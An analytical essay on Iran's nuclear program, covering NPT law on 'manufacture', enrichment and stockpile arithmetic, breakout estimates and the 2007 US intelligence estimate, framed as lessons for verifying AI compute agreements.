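# Judging intent from latent capability: Iran's nuclear program and its lessons for AI compute agreements

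## Hedging, weaponization and breakout: the terms and the law

Iran's civil nuclear program began under the shah, with help from the United States. The dispute over its purpose began in August 2002, when an exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and had not told international inspectors. Iran says it wants fuel for power reactors, while Western governments have feared that it wants a bomb. Much of the evidence also fits a third possibility, that Iran is acquiring the materials, equipment and skills for a weapon (its latent capability) while putting off the decision whether to make one. Analysts use the term hedging when a state deliberately keeps that option open.

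The United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026 while the purpose of its nuclear program was still in dispute. States that agreed to a compute limit, a cap on the computation used to train AI models, would face a similar problem because the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden training. Iran's case offers more than twenty years of experience with this problem.

Intent is hard to judge from an enrichment plant because the same gas centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that both reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Operators link centrifuges in cascades and pass the gas from stage to stage. They can stop below 5 percent uranium-235 for power reactor fuel or continue to about 90 percent for a weapon. An inspector therefore cannot determine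 from the number of centrifuges alone whether a state is making fuel, hedging by keeping a weapons option open, or starting a bomb program.

### What a bomb requires

A usable nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a device that makes the material explode, and a means of delivery. Civil industry overlaps much more with some of these than with others.

Fissile material has the most civil uses. It can be highly enriched uranium, which also fuels certain reactors, or plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel as it burns. Iran worked towards plants that could produce either one. Iranian officials said the heavy-water reactor at Arak was meant to make medical isotopes, but its spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Using that plutonium in a weapon would have required separating it chemically from the fuel, which is called reprocessing. The Congressional Research Service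 wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) that it knew of no evidence that Iran ever had a reprocessing plant. The dispute has therefore mostly been about uranium.

Weaponization is the work of building a nuclear device from enriched uranium, testing it and fitting it to a missile. The design that American officials and the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs) attribute to Iran's old weapons effort works by implosion: a shell of high explosive surrounds the core and squeezes it, quickly and evenly, until a chain reaction can sustain itself. To build it, engineers must turn enriched uranium gas into metal, cast and machine the metal into a core, and make a detonation system that fires the whole shell at the same moment. Little of this work has an obvious civil use, but some of it has other uses. Armies study high explosives for ordinary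 munitions, and physicists model the movement of neutrons for reactors. When the IAEA pressed Iran about such studies in 2008, Iran gave the convenient but not absurd excuse that a full answer would expose secrets about its conventional arms and missiles.

Missiles have almost no civil purpose, but many states lawfully own them and arm them with conventional warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US officials and the IAEA held that Iran's weapons effort of the early 2000s aimed to fit an implosion device to the Shahab-3 missile.

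Breakout here means a dash from a permitted position to a forbidden one. In the Iranian debate, officials nearly always use the word more narrowly, to mean making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A breakout time in that sense leaves out the time needed for the device and the missile. The American estimates behind the 2015 nuclear deal also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, even though US analysts thought it would more likely use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks, and it served that purpose well enough. But a short breakout time describes a stockpile and centrifuges, not preparation for breakout, which consists of acts a state takes in order to carry out the dash. A state can be a week away from having enough uranium without having taken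 any such acts.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The law starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Iran ratified in 1970. The treaty recognizes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In Article II those states promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", nor to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. In Article III they accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II.

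Lawyers still disagree about whether the right in Article IV covers enrichment or only power reactors, and whether a state forfeits that right by breaking its safeguards agreement. The parties also never defined "peaceful purposes". *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the phrase, finds very little guidance on what qualifies as peaceful. It relies instead on the warning signs that US officials have listed for purposes that are not peaceful, such as unmarked nuclear facilities.

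Iran concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974. Under such an agreement, a government declares its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, and inspectors check the declarations. The IAEA is also formally required to detect undeclared material, but in practice its inspectors see little beyond the declared sites. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) recounts that in 1992, after press reports of hidden plants, Iran let inspectors visit every site they chose, and they reported that everything they had seen was consistent with peaceful use. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2009) notes that before the revelations of 2002, the agency had complained that Iran was withholding information but had never found Iran in violation.

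The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement meant to narrow that gap. It gives inspectors access to more kinds of nuclear-related sites and lets them demand more information, so they can look for what a government has left out. Iran signed one in December 2003 but has never ratified it. Iran followed its terms until early 2006, and again under the 2015 deal until February 2021. Even without a protocol, the IAEA's director general can call for a special inspection of an undeclared place, possibly with the approval of the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency. If the state refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

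None of these safeguards was built to look for bomb designs. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization" and that its job was to make sure states declared all their nuclear material. A year later he told the Board that "absent some nexus to nuclear material" the agency's authority to pursue weapons work was limited. The Congressional Research Service adds that the IAEA may ask to visit a place that holds no nuclear material, but its members disagree about how far that right extends, and the Board would more readily back a request closely linked to nuclear material. Inspectors therefore have clear authority to look for undeclared uranium, even though it may reveal very little about a state's purpose, but only limited authority to look for more revealing evidence such as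 a computer model of a collapsing bomb core.

### What counts as "manufacture"

The treaty does not define "manufacture," the key verb in Article II. If the word meant only the final assembly of a bomb, a state could lawfully make every part as long as it did not put them together. But Article IV would protect almost no peaceful nuclear work if "manufacture" covered every step that might one day lead to a bomb.

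The usual starting point is testimony that William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1968, while senators were considering the treaty. Foster said that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity "was the acquisition of a nuclear explosive device" would "tend to show non-compliance". His two examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that "could only have relevance" to one. He added that other activities might also count, and that the United States did not believe a complete definition was possible. On this view, a state can breach the treaty well before it finishes a weapon, and the same act can be innocent in one program and a violation in another, depending on its purpose.

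In a much less quoted passage, Foster told the senators that neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling fissile material would violate Article II if the work was part of a peaceful program and under safeguards. He said much the same of fast breeder reactors and research on plutonium metal. He also warned that safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not by themselves settle whether an activity complied. The physicist James Acton found the passage in a history of the treaty and reprinted it in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008). He took it to permit nearly anything short of building a weapon, given safeguards and peaceful intent, but he thought intent impossible to establish in practice. He granted that a paragraph of Senate testimony hardly decides a point of international law.

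In 2005 the State Department applied Foster's test to Iran. In its compliance report, the department said that any judgment under Article II must take into account the "totality of the facts", including the state's purpose. It listed the breadth of Iran's program, nearly twenty years of secrecy and deception, covert procurement, repeated failures to report, and the lack of a reasonable economic case. It concluded that Iran was "pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons" and had therefore violated the treaty.

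The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts accept that reading, and their doubts are understandable. Foster's own examples are objects with an obvious purpose, such as a prototype bomb. The State Department was inferring purpose from a pattern, and every item in that pattern would also fit a state that wanted the option of a bomb but had not decided to build one. Such a state would also have reasons to hide what it was doing. Still, the narrow reading has a serious weakness, because a state can leave the parts with only one possible use until the very end, when a finding of non-compliance may come too late to matter.

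No tribunal has had to choose between the two readings. The NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a party has broken it, and the Security Council has never declared Iran in violation of the treaty. The State Department said in 2010 that the issues behind its finding were "unresolved", repeated this for several years, and said in 2016 that Iran had resolved them.

### Why a hedge can be lawful

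Suppose a state builds a large enrichment plant, declares it, opens it to inspectors, and stockpiles more enriched uranium than its reactors need. Under the narrow reading of Article II, it has not committed a violation. Under the broader reading, the answer is unclear, because the state's purpose is to be *able* to acquire a bomb, which is not quite the same as the purpose of acquiring one. Neither Foster's statement nor any other that the negotiators left settles the question.

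Undeclared nuclear material is a simpler case, as the events of 2002 and 2003 show. The rule then in force required Iran to give the IAEA design information on a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so Iran could lawfully build at Natanz without telling the agency until then. (In February 2003 it accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. It stopped applying that rule in 2007, though its safeguards agreement does not let a state drop such terms by itself.) Iran broke the agreement in ways much less conspicuous than Natanz. It had imported natural uranium without reporting it, tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium gas, and separated some plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor in Tehran.

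ElBaradei set out these failures in a November 2003 report, which, according to Treverton, found "no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities were related to a weapons program. ElBaradei later reported that Iran had taken corrective measures, but in September 2005 the Board still found Iran in non-compliance, based on the failures in the 2003 report. The Board did not have to establish what the uranium was for to make that finding. It did consider the program's purpose in giving grounds for the Security Council's interest, citing Iran's concealment and the "resulting absence of confidence" that the program was exclusively peaceful.

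The Security Council can make hedging that the NPT tolerates illegal for a particular state, as it did for Iran. In July 2006 it made the suspension of enrichment binding, while continuing to acknowledge Iran's rights under Article IV. Until those demands lapsed under the nuclear deal in January 2016, enrichment in Iran was unlawful whatever its purpose, even if it was declared and inspected. Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" clause in August 2025, and the demands returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China dispute that they are back in force.

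### Four questions that people run together

Much of the confusion about Iran's nuclear program comes from treating four questions as one: what Iran can do, what it has done, what it has decided, and what it would decide under pressure.

Iran's capability depends on its machines, stocks and skills, which outsiders can often measure. Rafael Grossi, the present director general, told the Associated Press in 2025 that Iran's stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Records of shipments and experiments, other documents, and traces of uranium can show what Iran has done, if they survive. A decision to build a bomb is harder to observe, because only a handful of people may know of it and the equipment may look the same the day before and the day after.

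James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, distinguished between these in January 2012. He told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, partly by building capabilities that would leave it better placed to produce them. He then said, "We do not know, however, if Iran will eventually decide to build nuclear weapons." Iran's leaders might not yet have made that decision, in which case spies could not have discovered it.

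People forecast such choices anyway. In 1974, when Iran was an American ally, US intelligence analysts wrote that if the shah were alive in the mid-1980s, and if other countries (India above all) had gone ahead with weapons, they had "no doubt Iran will follow suit". The analysts could cite no bomb program, so they were predicting how the shah would act in circumstances that had not arisen. The 1979 revolution removed him before their forecast could be tested.

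The legal tools only partly address these questions. An IAEA finding of non-compliance concerns what a state has done, chiefly with nuclear material. Foster's test is meant to show what a state has decided, based on its actions. A breakout estimate covers only a state's ability to produce fissile material. No article of the treaty addresses what a government would decide if it were attacked or its rivals armed themselves.

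### Chronology

The exile group disclosed Natanz in August 2002. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. By US assessments, it halted its organized weapons effort, the Amad plan, late that year; Iran denies that the effort existed. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. US intelligence published its judgment about the halt in December 2007. Iran and six powers concluded the nuclear deal in July 2015, and that December the Board closed its inquiry into the unresolved questions about weapons work, which the agency called "possible military dimensions". The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019 and ended the extra inspections in February 2021. The Board again found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025. Israel attacked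 the next day, and the United States attacked on June 21. A second US-Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On September 9 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press dispatch in the Los Angeles Times, reported that in mid-November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify the stockpile.

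## What enrichment and stockpiles show about intent

When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level no other state without nuclear weapons had reached. Inspectors had measured the material carefully, so the argument was mostly about its purpose. The stockpile's value as evidence of that purpose depends first on how close 60 percent enrichment is to a weapon, and it is much closer than it sounds.

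### How much of the work is done at 60 percent

An enrichment plant splits one stream of uranium into two, as MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains. The product is richer in uranium-235 than the feed, and the leftover stream, which engineers call the tails, is poorer. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let xF, xP and xW be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears:

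F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

Engineers measure the effort of pulling the streams apart in separative work units (SWU). To calculate it they use a "value function", which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

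Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram at 90 percent from 60 percent material and leaves tails of 20 percent. The two balance equations give 1.75 kilograms of feed and 0.75 kilograms of tails. V is 1.758 at 90 percent, 0.832 at 20 percent and 0.081 at 60 percent, so the work is 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081), or about 2.2 units. Starting from natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) and leaving tails of 0.3 percent, the plant would need 218 kilograms of feed and about 193 units of work.

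The 1.75 kilograms of 60 percent material had themselves taken about 219 units to make. About 99 percent of the effort on this route therefore comes before the last step. (The total is higher than 193 because the route leaves some 20 percent uranium unused.) If the plant strips its tails down to 0.3 percent at every stage, the total is 193 units however the operator divides the work, which makes the stages easier to compare:

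| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0 | 193 SWU |
| 5% (power reactor fuel) | 19 kg | 137 SWU (71%) | 56 SWU |
| 20% (research reactor fuel) | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU (90%) | 18 SWU |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU (98%) | 4.5 SWU |

The early stages of enrichment take so much work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant could keep all seven, it would have to remove 860 other atoms to reach 5 percent uranium-235. It would then have to remove about 105 more to reach 20 percent, 23 more to reach 60 percent, and 4 more to reach 90 percent.

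BASIC's *The IAEA and Iran* (2018), a security think tank's briefing, estimates more roughly that highly enriched uranium takes only about 20 percent more cost and effort than reactor fuel. The table gives about 40 percent for enriching from 5 to 90 percent, and the share changes with the tails and the target. On either figure, a state that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, whatever it intends. A large stock at 5 percent is therefore weak evidence of purpose. A stock at 60 percent is stronger evidence because the state has enriched well past what power reactors need and has little work left to reach 90 percent.

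### The stockpile and the figure of ten weapons

The main source for the stockpile is the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025). The agency estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, all of it as uranium hexafluoride. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 percent, 6,024 up to 5 percent and 2,391 up to 2 percent in the same form. The agency based its estimate on Iran's own figures, inspections up to the day before the attack, and how the plants had been running.

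The 60 percent figure was the most certain of these. In the previous quarterly report, dated May 31 and also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA said it had verified all the 60 percent material that Iran's two plants had produced. For lower grades, it had relied on Iranian estimates for a small part of the total since 2021.

Most of the stock of 60 percent uranium was recent. Grossi told the Board in March 2025 that it had grown from 182 to 275 kilograms in a quarter, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). By May 17 it had reached 408.6 kilograms. Iran had sped up production on December 5, 2024, when operators at Fordow, an underground plant, began making 60 percent uranium from 20 percent material instead of 5 percent. The change raised Fordow's output to more than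 34 kilograms a month.

Officials estimate how many weapons a stockpile could yield using the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), that is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. If all of Iran's 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 percent, they would contain 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 gives 10.6, the source of the usual figure of ten weapons.

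That division assumes no uranium-235 is lost in further enrichment. If the last step left tails of 20 percent, as in the worked example, the weapons-grade product would hold about nine significant quantities. The 25-kilogram figure is a larger source of uncertainty. The IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, because a significant quantity includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to calling it either the minimum needed for a bomb or the approximate amount a bomb takes. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. The IAEA also uses its figures to determine how often inspectors must visit. Halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the inspections, so any change would start a dispute over funding.

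Officials and experts have given other counts, partly because they measured different things. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence said in November 2024 that Iran's fissile stockpile, if enriched further, would be enough for "more than a dozen" weapons. The 60 percent stock then held little more than four significant quantities, so the larger number must have included lower grades. An expert quoted in RUSI's *US and Israel said Iran's nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026) recalled an estimate of about five weapons' worth in under a week, which is a rate of production. The European Union told the Board that Iran was producing more than one significant quantity a month. The IAEA's figures for February to May 2025 work out to about three in fourteen weeks, or slightly less than one a month.

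A bomb does not strictly require uranium enriched to 90 percent. *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say*, a 2026 article in Scientific American, cites the physicist Edwin Lyman's view that Iran might have been able to make a handful of smaller bombs from its 60 percent material without enriching it further. Stopping at 60 percent was therefore a less definite sign of restraint than it may seem.

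### What a breakout estimate leaves out

A breakout estimate combines the stockpile with the plants' capacity. One significant quantity at 90 percent is about 28 kilograms of uranium. By the formula above, producing it takes roughly 5,400 units of separative work from natural uranium, about 1,500 from 5 percent material, and between 60 and 130 from 60 percent material, depending on the tails. Because more enriched material needs so much less work, breakout time could fall sharply even without a large expansion of the plants.

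The 2015 deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent and limited its centrifuges, and US officials put the resulting breakout time at a year or more. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as a week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week". US officials said that returning to the deal's limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

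None of these estimates includes the time to build a device. When the deal was reached in 2015, US intelligence thought building one would take Iran about a year and could run in parallel with enrichment, so the whole project would take about a year. The State Department still estimated about a year for this work in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions. The Arms Control Association has suggested that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built warheads within six months.

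By 2022, the time Iran needed to build a bomb depended almost entirely on weaponization, so cutting breakout time from two weeks to one barely changed how soon it could have a first weapon. The cut did leave inspectors and foreign governments less time to detect a breakout while the uranium was still at a known plant, and the remaining work could be done in places that were much harder to find.

The IAEA's conversion time, a planning figure, is also easy to misread. The agency allows one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal bomb components, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates exclude transport and final assembly, and they assume that every necessary plant exists, that the state has tested its processes, and that it has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts. These assumptions are sensible for deciding how often to inspect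 a stock, but they do not describe Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports have indicated that Iran lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system, and it may also have too little experience in making uranium metal. In May 2025 inspectors found that the metal-making equipment at Isfahan was ready to operate, but that Iran had put no nuclear material into it.

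In March 2026, President Trump suggested that Iran had needed only "two weeks to four weeks" to make a nuclear weapon. He seems to have confused the time needed to enrich uranium to weapons grade with the time needed to produce a weapon. Scientific American notes that a working Iranian complex could have enriched the 60 percent stock to weapons grade in weeks, which may be where his number came from. But American bombers had hit the enrichment plants the previous June, and even with working plants, Iran would still have had to build the device. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, told the magazine there was "no evidence that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon."

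Breakout estimates can also be too long, because they assume Iran would use only its declared plants. The IAEA had measured the 60 percent uranium well, but in 2021 Iran stopped letting it monitor centrifuge production, and in June 2022 Iran removed the remaining surveillance equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where monitored equipment is, and it says it cannot restore that record for centrifuges. Neither the agency nor the US government has publicly described evidence of a secret enrichment plant, but a small one would have been enough to enrich the 60 percent material to weapons grade.

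### What was the 60 percent uranium for?

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) told the IAEA Board in June 2025 that enrichment to 60 percent had "no credible civilian justification" (E3, 2025). That September, they added that it raised "serious concerns about Iran's true intent" (E3, 2025).

The IAEA's figures support the claim about civil use. Power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and the Tehran Research Reactor runs on 20 percent. By May 2025, Iran had 1.6 kilograms of 60 percent uranium in targets, small pieces that a reactor irradiates, typically to make medical isotopes. Another 0.4 kilograms was scrap. Together these were less than half a percent of Iran's 60 percent uranium.

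Iran's use of its 20 percent uranium is just as telling about its intent. By mid-May 2025, technicians had fed 31.6 kilograms of it into a line that makes research reactor fuel. Between February and May, operators at Fordow fed about 378 kilograms into centrifuges to make 60 percent material. Iran was using up uranium it could have burned in a reactor to make material for which it had almost no civil use.

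Highly enriched uranium has lawful uses. Some research reactors use it as fuel, and safeguards agreements let a state withdraw material for submarine propulsion under an arrangement with the IAEA. For such uses to explain Iran's stockpile, Iran would have needed a reactor or vessel in prospect that would consume hundreds of kilograms. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, quoted by the International Crisis Group, made that explanation harder to support when he said that it could produce uranium enriched to 5, 20 and 60 percent, but that "at the moment, the need is for five per cent".

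In its formal answer of June 3, 2025, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that the NPT does not prohibit 60 percent enrichment and that both the enrichment and the stock were "fully under the Agency's monitoring and verification". Iran had a good case on those narrow points. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, and inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But neither point shows that the stock had a civil purpose.

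The absence of any evidence of diversion does not show that Iran's program is peaceful, though Iran also argued that this absence "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the program. Under an agreement like Iran's, the IAEA defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes. A state that is hedging leaves its uranium where it is, so it diverts nothing. IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, but the agency says this work "does not involve judgements about a State's intention". US intelligence agencies went further in 2007 and excluded declared civil enrichment from their definition of a nuclear weapons program.

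If the stock was not for civil use, it may have been for bargaining. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, took that view in 2021, calling the decision to stop at 60 percent a "political message" that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium. If bargaining was the main purpose, Iran's leaders must have wanted foreigners to see the material and been willing to give it up in return for concessions.

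Iran certainly wanted its enrichment to be seen. In December 2020 its parliament ordered the production of at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year, in a law whose title promised to lift sanctions. After Iran had made its first 25 kilograms at 60 percent, its atomic energy spokesman boasted that only countries with nuclear weapons could do the same, according to the International Crisis Group. This publicity fits a bargaining chip better than a fuel program. In its June 2025 note, Iran says it had agreed to an initiative of Grossi's on highly enriched uranium, which the Board then wrecked with a critical resolution in November 2024. About two weeks after that resolution, Iran stepped up production at Fordow. The sequence looks like bargaining, but it shows at most that Iran was willing to discuss the stockpile, not whether it would have handed it over.

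Some of Kelley's early evidence is now out of date. In SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, he noted that Iran cut the number of centrifuges making 60 percent material almost as soon as it started. He thought Iran probably wanted to use the tails to make 20 percent uranium and was matching the two flows. In SIPRI's *How much of a proliferation threat is Iran's uranium enrichment?*, he argued that making 20 percent uranium did not necessarily bring Iran closer to a weapon. Both points were reasonable in 2021, but by 2025 Iran was instead using its 20 percent stock to make 60 percent uranium faster.

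If Iran was hedging, its leaders valued the option of building a bomb for its own sake and would have been reluctant to bargain it away. They would have kept material close to weapons grade, perhaps kept the equipment for making uranium metal ready, and delayed the steps that would commit them to a weapon. Iran's conduct fits this interpretation well, but it also fits bargaining. The two are hard to distinguish because the same enriched uranium can be kept as a weapons option or traded in a deal. One faction may have wanted a deal while another wanted the option, and a government can put off choosing between them until it receives a serious offer.

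Preparing for breakout requires more than a reluctance to bargain away the stockpile. Someone must have decided to break out, or at least ordered work towards it, such as readying a hidden plant, making metal components, or planning to move the cylinders out of the inspectors' reach. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Scientific American that it was "not impossible to imagine" Iran had got into a breakout position, but also quite possible that it had not. The size of the stock, ten weapons' worth, does not settle the question, because nobody knows how large a bargaining chip Iran's leaders thought they needed. A state preparing to break out would also have had good reason not to accumulate its material at inspected sites, where its enemies could count it and bomb the plants, as they eventually did.

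Several of the most alarming facts are therefore compatible with bargaining, hedging and preparation alike: the growth of the stock, the short breakout time, the stop at 60 percent, and the removal of monitoring equipment. They count heavily against a purely civil explanation and do little to separate the other three. Metal made from the 60 percent uranium, or a missing cylinder of it, would have been more informative, and up to the attack the inspectors had reported neither at the sites they could visit. (Iran had made some uranium metal at 20 percent by 2021, which Kelley, writing for SIPRI, called a deliberate step away from the 2015 deal.)

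Iran's last declarations before the war were also ambiguous. On June 12, 2025, the day the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the agency that it would set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and replace older centrifuges at Fordow with more advanced ones. Iran may have been responding to the Board's finding, strengthening its option to build a weapon, or preparing to build one. Inspectors arranged to examine the new plant on June 13, but Israel attacked that day and they never went.

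## The 2007 US intelligence estimate

Measurements of uranium could not show whether anyone in Tehran had ordered work on a bomb. In 2007 the US intelligence agencies tried to answer that question using secret sources on the weapons work itself. They concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal written judgment that the agencies draft together and their chiefs approve, that Iran's government had run a weapons program and had stopped it in 2003. The government has published only the estimate's summary, about three pages of "key judgments", as *Iran* (2007) by the National Intelligence Council, the office that manages the drafting of such estimates. President George W. Bush later called the opening words "eye-popping", as Treverton recounts in his study of the episode for the CIA.

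### What the agencies judged

The estimate's first sentence contains two judgments. The agencies wrote with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program", and with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran "at a minimum is keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons". Together, these judgments describe a state that had stopped weaponization and was at least hedging. The public debate that followed was mostly about the first judgment.

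In a footnote, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and any secret work on converting and enriching uranium. They left out "Iran's declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment", even though American diplomats were trying to stop that enrichment. If the agencies had counted the declared work, they could not have written that the program had halted, because Iran had resumed enrichment in January 2006 and made significant progress installing centrifuges at Natanz in 2007.

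Each judgment carries a confidence level, which rates the evidence rather than how likely the judgment is to be true. High confidence generally means good information, or a question that allows a solid answer, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary. For example, the agencies had low confidence that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable fissile material, meaning that they thought it more likely than not but had poor evidence.

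| Judgment in November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, Iranian military bodies were developing nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| The halt in fall 2003 lasted at least several years | High |
| Iran stopped mainly because of scrutiny and pressure after its undeclared work came to light | High |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |
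| Iran did not have a nuclear weapon | Moderate to high |
| Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for one between 2010 and 2015 | Moderate |
| It would probably do so at secret plants rather than declared ones | Moderate |
| Iran had the capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to | High |
| Persuading its leaders to give up that goal would be difficult | Moderate |

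The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council agreed that the activities the agencies knew about had stopped, but because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that the entire weapons program had halted. This was a serious reservation because the council was in charge of the document, but it appears in parentheses below an opening sentence that gives the confidence in the main finding simply as high.

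The agencies reported that they did not know whether Iran intended at the time to develop nuclear weapons. They also lacked the intelligence to judge whether Tehran would maintain the halt indefinitely, or had perhaps already set deadlines or conditions for ending it.

The last page of the summary compares these findings with those of May 2005:

| | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's purpose | High confidence that Iran "currently is determined to develop nuclear weapons" | "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons" |
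| Effect of pressure | Determined despite "international pressure", though not "immovable" | High confidence that pressure was the main reason for the halt |
| Likely timing | Moderate confidence that a weapon was unlikely before "early-to-mid next decade" | Moderate confidence in enough uranium for one "sometime during the 2010-2015 time frame" |
| Earliest timing | Enough fissile material "by the end of this decade", given faster progress | Enough uranium by late 2009, but "very unlikely" |

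The dates hardly changed, but the agencies' view of Iran's purpose and of how it responded to pressure did. They wrote that Iran's halt in work on a bomb "suggests" it was less determined to have one than they had been judging since 2005. The 2005 finding that Iran was determined and the 2007 finding that it had halted the work could still both be true, since determined leaders may suspend such work when they fear getting caught.

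When reporters asked Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, how the government had got it wrong, he did not accept that it had. He said in the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007) that Iran really had run a secret weapons program, so the agencies had been right to worry. That defends a weaker claim than the agencies had made, because they wrote in the present tense in 2005, about a year and a half after the program stopped. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, was more straightforward, saying in an interview published as Fingar and Bruno's *Fingar* that he had no problem with calling the change an about-face.

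### How they reached the judgment

The council decided in late 2006 to update its 2005 assessment. Around the same time, members of Congress who feared that the administration was preparing for war with Iran added a requirement for a comprehensive estimate to that year's defense authorization act. The council got permission to split the work into three estimates, including the 2007 estimate.

The drafters wrote the 2007 estimate with the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in mind. Rules adopted since 2002 required the agencies that collect intelligence to assess their own sources formally, and required every estimate to define its words for probability. The drafters also stated that they did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons. *Understanding the NIE* (Squassoni, 2007) calls the document a backlash against both the 2002 estimate and the 2005 estimate on Iran. It says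 that the 2002 drafters had assumed Iraq's intentions and interpreted its capabilities to match, and that critics accused the 2005 drafters of assuming Iran's intentions too. Fingar had noticed this habit among nonproliferation specialists, who he said had "acquired a predisposition to see malign intentions" (quoted by Porter), while regional specialists held a wider mix of views.

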